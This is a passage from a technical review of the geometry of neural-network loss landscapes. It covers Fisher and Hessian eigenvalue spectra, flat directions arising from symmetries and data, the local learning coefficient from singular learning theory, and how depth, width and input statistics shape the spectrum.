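r_{t+1} = (I − ηK) r_t, where K = XXᵀ/N

and the rows of X are the inputs. K is the tangent kernel divided by N, so it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as F. Mao and colleagues assume that these are λ_i = exp(−c(i − 1)), so c sets how fast the data's eigenvalues decay. They draw the true weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ_* and the initial weights from one with standard deviation σ₀. The three controls are c, the ratio σ_*/σ₀ and the number of steps T.

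Each step multiplies the residual along the i-th eigenvector by 1 − ηλ_i, so gradient descent fits directions with large eigenvalues first. After T steps it has largely fitted about ln(2ηT)/c of them. With η = 0.5 and T = 1,000, that is about 14 directions for c = 0.5 and about 69 for c = 0.1. Training ten times as long adds only about 5 directions for c = 0.5 and 23 for c = 0.1.

To find the dimension of the paths, Mao and colleagues compute the covariance of the residuals over all steps and many random initializations. Apart from a small correction for the mean, the covariance is the sum of two parts.

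The targets give the first part, which describes the average path shared by all runs. Its coordinate along the i-th eigenvector is proportional to (1 − ηλ_i)ᵗ. These powers form another Vandermonde matrix, so the average path is close to a low-dimensional one for the same reason that the polynomial had flat directions. Mao and colleagues prove that the eigenvalue in place 1 + 2i is less than 4ρ⁻²ⁱ times the largest, where

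ρ = exp(π² / (2 ln(8λ₁/λ_N − 4))).

For 50 examples and c = 0.2, ρ is about 1.5, so the eleventh eigenvalue is at most about 6% of the largest. In the experiments, the eigenvalues typically fell about twice as fast as the bound requires.

The random initial weights give the second part. Multiplied by T, its eigenvalues are

(σ₀²/η) · [1 − (1 − ηλ_i)²ᵀ] / (2 − ηλ_i).

The initialization's contribution to the spectrum is roughly constant, at about σ₀²/2η, in directions that training has already fitted. In the other directions it is about σ₀²Tλ_i, so it falls as fast as the data's eigenvalues λ_i. The combined spectrum often has a steep head from the targets, then a plateau and a steep tail from the initialization.

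The controls affect this picture as follows:

- A larger c shortens the plateau, because gradient descent fits fewer directions in the same time. It also weakens the bound on the first part, so faster decay in the data does not always give a lower dimension.
- A larger σ_*/σ₀ makes the shared path dominate the differences between runs. When the ratio is above about 9, there is a wide range of settings in which fewer than three dimensions hold 95% of the variance.
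- A larger T usually lengthens the plateau and raises the dimension. The exception is slowly decaying data with a large σ_*/σ₀, where long training brings all runs to nearly the same good fit.

Mao and colleagues place most of their 2023 experiments in the region of large σ_*/σ₀, where short training on data with fast decay gives a low dimension. The analysis also applies to kernel methods, with the kernel matrix in place of K, and therefore to very wide networks whose tangent kernel hardly changes during training. It does not cover networks that learn new features.

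In linear regression, the Fisher matrix is F = XᵀX/N at every step and for every initialization, so of the three controls, only c affects its non-zero eigenvalues. The other two change the path without changing F. Two experiments with identical Fisher spectra can therefore produce paths of very different dimension, so the shared path of the CIFAR-10 networks is limited evidence about their Fisher matrices.

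### The read-out geometry of language models

The evidence is less direct for text. Mao and colleagues found a sloppy correlation spectrum in Wikipedia passages, but they represented the passages by the internal activations of BERT, a trained language model, so the spectrum may partly reflect BERT.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, links a Fisher spectrum to the statistics of language more closely, though the matrix concerns output directions and not weights. In its last step, a language model compares its final hidden state with a vector u_a for each token a, which gives the probability p_a that this token comes next. With the weights held fixed, the sensitivity of these probabilities to a change in the hidden state is

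H = Σ_a p_a (u_a − ū)(u_a − ū)ᵀ, where ū = Σ_a p_a u_a.

This matrix has one row for each coordinate of the hidden state, so it is tiny compared with the P × P matrix F.

Picozzi standardized the token vectors in models from several families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that the ith eigenvalue of H is roughly proportional to 1/i for i from 2 to 80. The token probabilities largely explain this pattern. If the vectors u_a − ū were perpendicular to one another, each token would contribute one eigenvalue, equal to p_a|u_a − ū|². These products, sorted by size, predicted the 8th to 32nd eigenvalues to within a typical factor of 1.15 to 1.23, on new contexts and in nine models from five families. In synthetic tests, the prediction failed when the token vectors were strongly aligned, as expected.

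To test the cause, Picozzi trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on eight pairs of artificial languages. The languages in each pair had the same token frequencies and average unpredictability, but different rules for which token follows which. The distances between the models' predicted distributions changed almost exactly as intended when the rules changed, but hardly changed with the architecture. This is strong evidence that the data determine the geometry of the outputs, as expected for models that predict their data well.

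The argument does not yet extend from outputs to weights. The weight-space matrix F depends not only on the same token probabilities, through the softmax factor Q, but also on the Jacobian with respect to every weight, which Picozzi did not study. The exponent of about −1 is close to the −0.96 that Meterez and colleagues measured for F in their language model. However, their measurement covers the 100,000th to the 10-millionth eigenvalue of a much larger matrix, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

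## The view that flat directions are redundancies of the parameterization

A third account of the concentration attributes flat directions in general to redundancy in the parameterization. Many parameter settings compute the same function, so the parameters can move among them without changing any output. In the linear network solved by hand, this redundancy makes about a million eigenvalues exactly zero whatever the data. Some redundancy comes from the architecture alone, but most of what researchers have measured in trained networks also depends on the weights and the data.

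### Symmetries and their zero eigenvalues

A symmetry is a transformation of the parameters that leaves the function unchanged for every input. A continuous symmetry traces a curve θ(t) through the current parameters θ(0), and the output stays constant along it. Differentiating the output at t = 0 gives J_n v = 0 on every input, where v = θ′(0) is the curve's tangent at θ(0). F is an average of the products J_nᵀQ_nJ_n, so Fv = 0. Each independent direction of continuous symmetry therefore adds one zero eigenvalue. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, also preserves the function, but it is a discrete change, so it adds no zero eigenvalues.

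For the Hessian, the same conclusion holds only where the gradient of the loss is zero. Differentiating the constant loss twice along the curve gives vᵀHv = −∇L · θ″(0). If the curve bends, a network that is still training can therefore have curvature along v.

The best-known example is the rescaling of rectified linear units. Such a unit returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the effect. This gives one flat direction per hidden unit. A network with 256 inputs, three hidden layers of 128 units and ten outputs has 67,210 parameters but only 384 hidden units, so rescaling accounts for only 0.6% of its directions.

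The factors of a matrix product can vary far more freely. If two neighbouring layers with k units between them multiply the input by UV, then replacing U by UG⁻¹ and V by GV leaves the product unchanged for any invertible k × k matrix G. This gives up to k² flat directions. The linear network has k = 1,000, so 1,000,000 of its flat directions come from this symmetry. Another 1,000 come from adding any vector to the hidden biases and correcting the output bias s to match. The total, 1,001,000, equals the number of zero eigenvalues found earlier, so symmetry explains every flat direction of that network.

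Duplicated units are a different case. Take two rectified linear units with d inputs, no biases and the same incoming weights w. Only the sum of their outgoing weights a₁ and a₂ affects the output, so increasing one and decreasing the other by the same amount changes nothing. Changes δ₁ and δ₂ to the incoming weights also cancel, to first order, whenever a₁δ₁ + a₂δ₂ = 0. To first order, the pair's 2(d + 1) parameters affect the output through only d numbers, which leaves d + 2 flat directions. Two units with unrelated incoming weights have only two, one from rescaling each unit. With 100 inputs, duplication therefore raises the number of flat directions from 2 to 102 out of 202, and the extra 100 disappear once the two units' incoming weights point in different directions.

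### What remains after dividing out the symmetries

Flatness that comes from a symmetry gives no information about the function a network computes, because every network with the same architecture has it. Moving along a symmetry can also change the non-zero eigenvalues without changing the function. For f(x) = awx, with inputs whose mean square is one, the Fisher matrix F has one non-zero eigenvalue, a² + w². It is 2 for a = w = 1 and about 100 for a = 10 and w = 0.1, although both settings compute f(x) = x.

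*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) removes this ambiguity by treating all settings that a symmetry connects as a single point. The paper measures distances on the resulting space, called a quotient, by the mean squared change in the output over a sample. This amounts to using the regression Fisher matrix without its symmetry directions. For f(x) = awx, the quotient has one coordinate, the slope aw, and the sensitivity to it is 1 at both settings.

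Dong and Cheng study networks with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ a_i σ(w_i·x), and take the quotient of parameter space by rescalings and permutations. They call a parameter setting regular if all its flat directions come from these symmetries, so none remain on the quotient. A setting is not regular if a unit's weights are zero, two units coincide, or the units' contributions are otherwise linearly dependent.

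It also fails on small samples. With m units and d inputs, dividing out the rescalings leaves md directions, but the rank bound allows at most N of them to be sensitive on N examples. A network with 100 units and 1,000 inputs therefore has no regular setting on fewer than 100,000 examples, and some flat directions always remain after the rescalings are divided out.

The number of flat directions that remain also depends on which symmetries one divides out. If σ squares its input, the network's function depends on the parameters only through the symmetric matrix Q = Σ a_i w_i w_iᵀ. Twenty such units with ten inputs have 220 parameters, while Q has 55 independent entries, so at least 165 directions are flat. Rescaling individual units accounts for 20 of these. The remaining directions, at least 145, mix the weights of different units in ways that leave Q unchanged.

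### Flat oceans around trained networks

The remaining directions could still be flat only in the immediate neighbourhood of θ. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, tested how far the flatness extends. Their main network is the 67,210-parameter one described above, trained on 60,000 MNIST digits with squared-error loss. They looked for "flat oceans", convex regions of parameter space where the outputs on a given dataset, usually a fixed set of 10,000 training images, stay constant or nearly so. With ten outputs, the rank bound for these images is 100,000, more than the number of parameters, so the sample size alone does not make any direction flat.

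Their construction starts within one layer. Let h_i be the activations entering the layer on input i, and let D_i hold the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the layer's pre-activations. A change A to the layer's weights then changes the output by D_i A h_i, as long as no unit switches on or off. This can be zero on every input for three reasons:

- The activations entering the layer never vary along the directions to which A responds, so A h_i = 0.
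- The layers above ignore the change, so D_i A = 0.
- A would affect the output only through combinations of incoming activations and active downstream units that never occur on the same input.

Once the networks reached high accuracy, flat directions made up 16–64% of the parameters in the second and third hidden layers, and unused incoming activations explained only 0–7%. Most of the rest came from combinations that never occur. A rectified linear unit's incoming weights matter only on the images that activate the unit, so the more selective the unit is, the more freely its weights can vary. This selectivity explained 92.7–100% of the flat directions in the third category.

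Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured how far the parameters can move along random directions within the flat space before the outputs change by more than 0.001 (root mean square). For the fully connected networks, they certified with 95% confidence that the change stays within this tolerance along at least 90% of these directions, at every tested distance up to 0.316. For convolutional networks late in training, the certified distance was 1. Both distances are at least a hundred times the distance certified for ordinary random directions.

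Exact symmetries account for a small share of the flat directions. In three networks with hidden layers of 64 units, flat changes made independently in each layer accounted for 94.3–94.7% of the directions with zero sensitivity. Rescaling directions accounted for about another 5%, leaving 0.18–1.23% unexplained. Almost all the flatness not due to rescaling depended on which units respond to which images.

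By the end of training, the flat space of the 64-unit networks contained nearly all the directions in which the Hessian had numerically zero eigenvalues, but only 95.2% of those for the Gauss–Newton matrix, which for squared error is F up to a constant. Rescaling is a likely reason for the difference, because rescaling directions always have zero sensitivity under F but have some curvature under the Hessian unless the gradient is exactly zero.

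The flat directions mostly remain flat on inputs other than the images used to find them. When Lanzillotta and Hofmann doubled the dataset with new digits, between 93.8% and 99.0% of the flat space in the hidden layers remained flat. On pure noise, 99.9% remained flat in the second layer and 98.9% in the third. One would expect this if many units had become inactive on almost any input, in which case part of the flat space is unused capacity.

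The size of the flat space varied greatly with architecture. At the end of training, it took up 6.7% of the second layer's parameters at a width of 32 and 87.9% at a width of 256. Going from two to five hidden layers at a width of 128 reduced the share from 79.9% to zero. Networks with GELU, a smooth activation function, had no exactly flat directions within layers but still had a large approximately flat space. Networks of leaky rectified linear units, which never switch off completely, had exactly flat directions, so exact flatness seems to depend on a piecewise-linear activation function.

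### Following flat directions further

A flat ocean is a region of straight lines, but the set of parameters that preserve the outputs generally curves. Huang and colleagues follow it with a method called Hessian null space continuation, which repeats three operations:

1. Take a small step in a random direction among the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below a chosen fraction of the largest.
2. Take a few gradient-descent steps that bring the outputs back to those of the original network.
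3. If the outputs still differ by more than a set amount, recompute the flat directions at the new position.

The method can also steer the walk towards a goal, such as making the internal activations as different as possible from the original ones. It then follows the gradient of that goal, but multiplies the gradient's component along each eigenvector v_i by 1/(1 + λ_i/μ), which suppresses movement along sensitive directions. The constant μ sets how flat a direction must be to avoid most of this suppression.

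They applied this to the recurrent networks whose full spectrum they had computed. With three channels to remember, each network needs eight memory states, and after ordinary training each state is a fixed point of the network's activity. Along an undirected walk, the fixed points disappeared, and the activity instead kept drifting within eight separate regions without affecting the output. Steered walks changed the internal activity more than retraining from a new random start did, while moving the weights less. All 131 networks in one comparison, including those saved along the walks, solved the task with more than 99.9% accuracy.

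The new networks were not equivalent under other conditions. One steered network recovered less well from disturbances to its activity, and another gradually lost its memory when the pause between pulses was long. Unlike an exact symmetry, a direction that is flat on a given set of inputs can therefore change a network's behaviour under other conditions. Huang and colleagues also report alternative internal representations in vision transformers, and reinforcement-learning agents that behaved differently but received similar rewards.

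### Why training stays near one minimum

Noisy training usually settles near a single solution rather than wandering through these extended low-loss regions. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, attribute this to changes in curvature. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and connected pairs of solutions by curved paths of low loss. The loss along a path was often lower than at its ends, but the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace both rose sharply away from the ends.

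A valley with a level floor shows why this matters. Let the loss be ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the valley and g(y) the steepness of its walls. With random noise of temperature T, x fluctuates with variance T/g. The average force along the valley is then

−½g′(y)·T/g(y) = −d/dy [½T log g(y)],

which points towards the flatter part even though the floor is level. (Di Carlo and colleagues' version lacks the factor of ½.) Where the walls are four times as steep, the system spends half as much time. If ten sensitive directions all become four times as steep together, the fraction is 1/2¹⁰, or about a thousandth. Researchers call such a force entropic because it comes from the available volume and disappears without noise.

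To observe the force directly, Di Carlo and colleagues placed networks partway along a path and continued training, returning the parameters to the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted back towards the nearer end, even where this raised the loss. They drifted faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, both of which increase the noise.

In another experiment, they trained copies of one network together up to a certain epoch and then separately. A longer shared phase lowered the loss on the straight line between the finished copies. The curvature still rose between the copies when the loss barrier had mostly disappeared. A larger network trained on CIFAR-100 behaved similarly.

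Training left the path sideways when the parameters were not regularly returned to it, so the experiment measures a force along chosen paths and cannot rule out other routes. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for finding paths may also favour unusual ones. They also point out a limit to the quotient view. Gradient descent responds to curvature in the actual parameters, so training can proceed differently from two settings that compute the same function.

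### Redundancy in Bayesian posteriors

Bayesian neural networks offer a way to look for redundancy at many parameter settings at once. A prior distribution describes which weights are plausible before any data, and the posterior reweights them by how well they fit the data. Along a flat direction the data carry no information, so the posterior should be as wide as the prior. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) derives this from a local quadratic approximation. For regression with unit noise and a Gaussian prior of variance τ², the posterior variance along v_i is 1/(1/τ² + Nλ_i), which equals τ² when λ_i is zero.

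They also calculate how weight is shared when a wide network has several copies of a rectified linear unit that a smaller network would need only once. The copies can divide the original unit's squared weight in any proportion without changing the function or the total squared weight. For a unit with p inputs, the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter (p + 1)/2. With two copies, every split is equally likely if the unit has one input, but if it has 999, each copy's share is nearly always close to half, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points.

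Kobialka and colleagues tested for redundancy by sampling from the posteriors of networks with one hidden layer, grouping units with similar activations, and looking for combinations of activations that are the same on every training example. Such redundancies were more common in larger networks, and in large networks they appeared at nearly every sampled parameter setting. This extends the evidence beyond single trained networks, although all the models were small.

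The distributions of individual weights are less informative. In some of the largest experiments, with 10 million samples from 10,000 independent runs, many weights in the middle layers had almost the same distribution as under the prior. The data had still constrained them, because the weights were strongly correlated with one another. Like the diagonal of F, the distributions of individual weights don't show which combinations of parameters matter.

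### Regular and singular models

If the spectrum has no gap, the number of flat directions depends on the threshold. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry, replaces the threshold with the rate at which the set of good parameters shrinks as the required accuracy increases.

A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and F has no zero eigenvalues anywhere. Otherwise it is singular. A network is singular if it has a continuous symmetry or if two of its units can become identical.

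Let L be the expected loss over the data distribution, and let θ* be a local minimum of L. Write V(ε) for the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of L(θ*). Building on Watanabe's work, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the local learning coefficient (LLC) by the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^LLC (−log ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0,

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive integer. In a regular model, the loss is quadratic near its minimum, so the good parameters form an ellipsoid whose P axes all shrink as √ε. The volume shrinks as ε^(P/2), and the LLC is P/2. Redundancy lowers it. When m = 1, halving a small tolerance takes about LLC more bits to specify the set of good parameters.

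Unlike eigenvalues, the LLC does not depend on the units of the parameters. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants, so it can change c but not the exponent.

The LLC measures how precisely a particular model's parameters must be set, so a low LLC does not mean that the function is simple. Lau and colleagues give the example of a one-parameter model that computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. At w = 1 the model computes f₁ and has an LLC of ½. At w = 0 it computes f₂ but has an LLC of only 1/16, because small changes in w there hardly affect w⁸.

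### Why a quadratic approximation miscounts

The losses w₁² + w₂² and w₁²w₂⁴ are both zero at the origin. For w₁² + w₂², the parameters with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The exponent of ε in the area is 1, half the number of parameters.

For w₁²w₂⁴, consider the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1. The loss is below ε if |w₁| < √ε/w₂², which holds across the whole square when |w₂| < ε^¼. Adding up the area over all values of w₂ gives

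V(ε) = 8ε^¼ − 4ε^½.

The first term dominates as ε shrinks, so the LLC is ¼.

| Tolerance ε | Area where w₁² + w₂² < ε | Area where w₁²w₂⁴ < ε |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00031 | 0.76 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.000000031 | 0.080 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0000000000031 | 0.0080 |

The Hessian of w₁²w₂⁴ is the zero matrix at the origin, because the loss has no terms below sixth order. A quadratic approximation would therefore incorrectly predict an exponent of 0, meaning that the area never shrinks, and counting parameters would incorrectly predict 1. The logarithm in the volume law appears for losses such as w₁²w₂², where the same calculation gives √ε(4 − 2 log ε), an LLC of ½ with m = 2.

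The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is the mean squared error of a tiny network, f(x) = w₁(w₂x)², when the target is always zero and the inputs are suitably scaled. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, finds that this network has an LLC of ¼ when the target is zero and ½ when the target is any other function the network can compute.

The size of the error has general limits for networks with smooth (analytic) activation functions that can represent the true relationship. Suppose F has r non-zero eigenvalues at θ*. A change of coordinates turns the loss into a sum of r squares plus a remainder in the other P − r coordinates. The remainder cannot start with cubic terms, because the loss would then fall below its minimum on one side, so it starts at fourth order or later. Each square contributes ½ to the LLC, and each remaining coordinate contributes at most ¼ on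 average, so

r/2 ≤ LLC ≤ r/2 + (P − r)/4.

Counting the sensitive directions, those along which the loss rises quadratically, gives only a lower limit on the local learning coefficient (LLC). For a network with a million parameters and 10,000 sensitive directions, the LLC could be anywhere between 5,000 and 252,500.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space of millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC from how much the loss rises when the parameters move randomly around a trained solution:

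1. Start at the trained parameters θ*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, L_B, and update the parameters by (η/2)[−(N/log N)∇L_B(θ) + γ(θ* − θ)] plus Gaussian noise of variance η in each coordinate. The term with γ pulls the parameters back towards θ*.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and discard the steps before the loss levels off.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract the loss at θ*, and multiply by N/log N.

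This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. If the pull is weak, in the long run it visits parameters with probability proportional to exp(−NL/log N). If V(ε) is proportional to ε^LLC, the excess loss ε then has a density proportional to ε^(LLC−1) exp(−Nε/log N). Its mean is LLC · log N/N, so multiplying the average excess loss by N/log N gives the LLC. Lau and colleagues conjecture but have not proved that the pull leaves this estimate unchanged for suitable γ.

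They checked the estimator on deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi derived an exact formula in 2024. They generated 545 random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters. Those in the largest class had 2 to 40 hidden layers of 500 to 3,000 units. To create further redundancy, they reduced each weight matrix to a random rank with probability one half. The estimates closely followed the exact values at every size, both at the true parameters and at solutions found by gradient descent.

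This is good evidence that the method scales, but each size class needed its own settings, and some runs diverged. Aoyagi's formula also gives the smallest LLC among all the best solutions, while each estimate is for only one of them. No such check exists for nonlinear networks of realistic size, including the image classifiers and language models that Lau and colleagues applied the estimator to.

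The step size η matters most. If it is too small, the parameters do not spread out in the available time and the estimate is too low, while too large a step causes numerical errors that raise the estimate or make the run diverge. To check the step size, Lau and colleagues calculate the probability that a related exact sampler would accept each step, and aim for an average of 0.90 to 0.95. The step size should be reduced when this probability is too low, because low acceptance is a sign of steps that are too large, but they advise increasing it. A large γ overwhelms the effect of the loss, while a small one lets the parameters move to a region of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative.

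On a purely quadratic loss, a direction with eigenvalue λ_i > 0 contributes ½λ_i/(λ_i + z) to the estimate instead of ½, where z = γ log N/N. For N = 1,000,000 and γ = 1, z is about 0.000014, and the estimate misses more than half of the contribution from any direction with a smaller positive eigenvalue. The length of the run sets a higher threshold, because after T steps the parameters have spread out fully only along directions with eigenvalues well above log N/(NηT). For the largest linear networks, with 50,000 steps and η = 2 × 10⁻⁸, this threshold is about 0.014.

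The threshold probably made little difference in those tests, because large weights and inputs give linear networks very large non-zero eigenvalues. In a network with a continuous spectrum, many directions could lie below the threshold, and the estimate would then depend on how long the sampler ran.

### Exact values and bounds

Graziani's exact results for networks with polynomial activation functions show when the LLC equals half the number of sensitive directions. Let d be the number of parameters minus the dimension of the symmetry group. If F has rank d at every parameter setting that computes a given function, the LLC is d/2 and the multiplicity is 1. If the rank falls to r < d at one of these settings and no unit has degenerated, the LLC there is at most (d + r)/4, which is less than d/2.

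Graziani's result also has a geometric interpretation. The set of functions that a polynomial network can compute may cross itself or have sharp points, called cusps. At a cusp, the rank of F falls, and the LLC falls with it. A crossing does not lower the LLC, because the parameters near any one setting give functions on only one branch.

The same arithmetic applies to the linear network solved by hand. It has 1,002,001 parameters and 1,001,000 symmetry directions, which leaves 1,001 non-zero eigenvalues. Its LLC is half that number, 500.5, whereas half the parameter count would be about 501,000.

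*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives exact LLC values for a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions and reconstructs them. The network has 18 parameters and one continuous symmetry, a rotation of the two-dimensional space. In its best solution, the six features form a regular hexagon, and the LLC is (18 − 1)/2 = 8.5. A worse solution arranges five features in a pentagon and ignores the sixth. The ignored feature's two weights and one bias can then change freely, which lowers the LLC by 3/2 to 7. These three free directions come from the solution rather than the architecture, as do those of the inactive units in the flat oceans.

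Redundant units can lower the LLC much further. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a bound for networks with one hidden layer. One example is a network of 100 tanh units with one input, one output and no biases, when the true function is zero. At the setting where all weights are zero, the bound depends on how many terms of the tanh power series can be included before the sum of their degrees exceeds the number of incoming weights, which is 100. The degrees are 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the first ten add up to exactly 100, so the LLC is at most half of ten, which is 5. Half the parameter count is 100, while a quadratic count would give 0 because F is zero at this point.

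With one input, Kurumadani's bound matches exact values that Aoyagi had already calculated. With two or more inputs, it can be too high, as it is for some linear networks. In deep linear networks, where Aoyagi's formula is exact, Lau and colleagues found that the LLC falls as layers are added, even though the number of parameters rises.

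## Evidence on whether width, depth, data or labels set the spectrum

Width, data and redundancy could each make most directions flat, so a spectrum with few sensitive directions does not favour any one account. A better test changes one factor and holds the others fixed, because the accounts then predict different results:

| Change | Width account | Data account | Redundancy account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
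| Widen the hidden layers | Largest eigenvalue grows as M, mean shrinks as 1/M | Non-zero eigenvalues fall off at the same rate | More zero eigenvalues |
| Make the inputs vary equally in all directions | Outliers stay | Eigenvalues below the outliers level out | Zeros from symmetries stay |
| Add layers | Same powers of M, different constants | Rate of fall stays about the same | More symmetries, so more zeros |
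| Randomize the labels | No change before training, little afterwards in very wide networks | Little change | Zeros from symmetries stay, others may change |

Labels do not appear in the definition of F, so they can affect it only by changing the parameters that training reaches.

### Inputs without a decaying spectrum

In an early test, Sagun and colleagues showed that the spectrum depends on the data by comparing exact Hessians for the same architecture on MNIST digits and on random patterns. Random patterns differ from digits in many ways, so this comparison cannot identify which property of the data is responsible.

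Yang and colleagues mainly varied how fast the input variances fall from one dimension to the next. They drew 50,000 training inputs from a 200-dimensional Gaussian whose i-th variance was proportional to exp(−ci), and labeled them with a randomly initialized teacher network with ten outputs. They then trained fully connected networks on this data. The largest variance is only 1.2 times the smallest at c = 0.001, but more than 400 million times the smallest at c = 0.1.

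Yang and colleagues report that networks do not have sloppy Fisher and Hessian spectra when their training inputs do not have a sloppy spectrum. The plots in Mao's dissertation, which show the 500 largest eigenvalues, support the narrower claim that inputs with a nearly uniform spectrum flatten the tail of the Fisher and Hessian spectra but leave a group of large eigenvalues at the top. At c = 0.1, the Fisher and Hessian eigenvalues fall by about three orders of magnitude. At c = 0.001, they still drop sharply after about the first 100 and then level out.

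The fall at c = 0.1 is roughly what the inputs alone would produce. In Kühn and Rosenow's CIFAR-10 network, each important input direction contributed nine sensitive directions, one for each softmax output difference. If the same holds here, 500 eigenvalues correspond to about 56 input directions, over which the variance falls by a factor of about 270. A drop at the top of the spectrum could account for the rest of the fall.

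The total input variance also changed with c. Yang and colleagues meant to keep it constant, but their formula does this only if the variances fall almost to zero by the 200th coordinate. The total is about 48 at c = 0.1 and about 9 at c = 0.001. This fivefold difference can raise or lower the whole spectrum, but it should not flatten the tail. The teacher also labels the two sets of inputs differently, so the class proportions may differ.

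### Low-dimensional training paths on the same kind of data

A second experiment from the same group seems to contradict this result. Mao and colleagues trained fully connected networks in 160 configurations on similar artificial data, with five classes and decay rates of 0.001 and 0.5. The networks' predictions followed low-dimensional paths at both decay rates. The first ten dimensions captured 99% of the structure of the pairwise distances according to the paper's appendix, or 87% according to its main text. The share was slightly lower for inputs with the faster decay.

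One of the two experiments measures F, which describes how the predictions respond to every small parameter step from a single point. The other measures training paths, which include only the predictions that the network passes through. The two can differ greatly in dimension, as linear regression shows. Suppose all N non-zero eigenvalues of F equal one. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η then multiplies every residual by 1 − η, so the predictions move in a straight line from their starting values to the targets. If all runs start with the same predictions, they all follow that line. The paths then span only one dimension, although F has N equally sensitive directions.

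Low-dimensional paths on nearly uniform inputs therefore don't count as evidence against the inputs' effect on F. When Mao and colleagues started training from ten widely separated sets of predictions, ten dimensions still captured 85% of the structure for both kinds of data. Paths from different starts merged quickly on the decaying inputs but stayed further apart on the nearly uniform ones. In their 2025 paper, they describe the paths from such unusual starts as not low-dimensional, so whether paths qualify as low-dimensional also depends on the cutoff used.

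### Depth with balanced data

Many authors attribute the gap between outliers and bulk to inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, prove that a gap can arise without such inputs. Their model is a linear network with L layers and no biases, f(x) = W_L⋯W₁x, trained with squared loss. They make four main assumptions:

- The d input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
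- The target is a linear map with r singular values equal to one and the rest equal to zero.
- Every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers.
- All layers start with the same singular values, and their singular vectors line up with one another and with those of the target.

When the network has C outputs and at most C inputs, the Hessian after long training has r² eigenvalues near L and r(d + C − 2r) near one, and the rest are zero. The residuals vanish as the network fits the target, so F has the same spectrum.

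The factor L comes from counting the layers that can make a given change to the network's overall map. Consider a change that makes an output direction u respond to an input direction v:

- If the network already uses both u and v, each of the L layers can make the change, and their contributions add up to L.
- If it uses only u, the first layer alone can make the change, by passing on an input direction that it previously blocked. If it uses only v, the last layer alone can make it.
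- If it uses neither, no small change to a single layer has this effect.

Deng and colleagues tested the theorem on a three-layer network with 10 inputs, 16 outputs, hidden layers of 20 units and r = 4. As predicted, 16 of its 920 eigenvalues formed the upper group and 72 formed the lower one, and those in the upper group were about three times as large. In networks with two to seven layers, this ratio stayed close to the number of layers, L. The same was true with a tanh after every layer, although tanh is nearly linear for small values and so differs less from the theory than a rectified linear unit would.

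The theorem shows that a gap can arise without uneven inputs. The gap still depends on the task, because the rank r of the target determines how many eigenvalues are in each group. If the numbers of inputs and outputs both equal r, the lower group disappears and every non-zero eigenvalue is near L. The gap is also modest. With seven layers, the groups differ by a factor of seven, whereas the hidden biases in the two-layer linear network solved by hand separated one eigenvalue from the rest by a factor of about 20.

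The proof also requires the layers' non-zero singular values to be close together. The paper describes this condition as easier to meet in deeper networks, but the allowed ratio of the largest to the smallest falls from 1.41 for two layers to 1.18 for seven. In this model, training drives all these singular values towards one anyway, but it would not do so for a target with unequal singular values.

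Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derive a formula that covers unequal singular values. Let s_i be the squares of the singular values that the layers share. For inputs with equal, unit variance in all directions, each pair of singular values gives an eigenvalue

λ_ij = s_iᴸ⁻¹ + s_iᴸ⁻²s_j + … + s_jᴸ⁻¹,

with one term per layer. If both values are one, the sum is L. If one of them is zero, only a single term remains, which gives the lower group of Deng and colleagues.

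Much of the depth effect seems to disappear on real images. Singh and colleagues prove that the largest eigenvalue lies between a lower bound and an upper bound L times as large, where L is the number of layers. For two-layer networks, the eigenvalue was close to the upper bound on whitened images, which vary equally in all directions, and close to the lower bound on the original images. This is probably because only the first layer acts on the raw inputs, and the later layers add little along the direction in which the images vary most. With two layers, the bounds differ only by a factor of two, so a test on deeper networks would be more informative.

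### Why the number of outliers tracks the number of classes

Wide random networks have one outlier eigenvalue per output before training on any labels. With squared loss, the last layer is enough to show why. Its block of F contains one copy of E[hhᵀ] for each output, where h is the vector of activations entering the layer. If the average activation m is non-zero, each copy has an eigenvalue of at least |m|².

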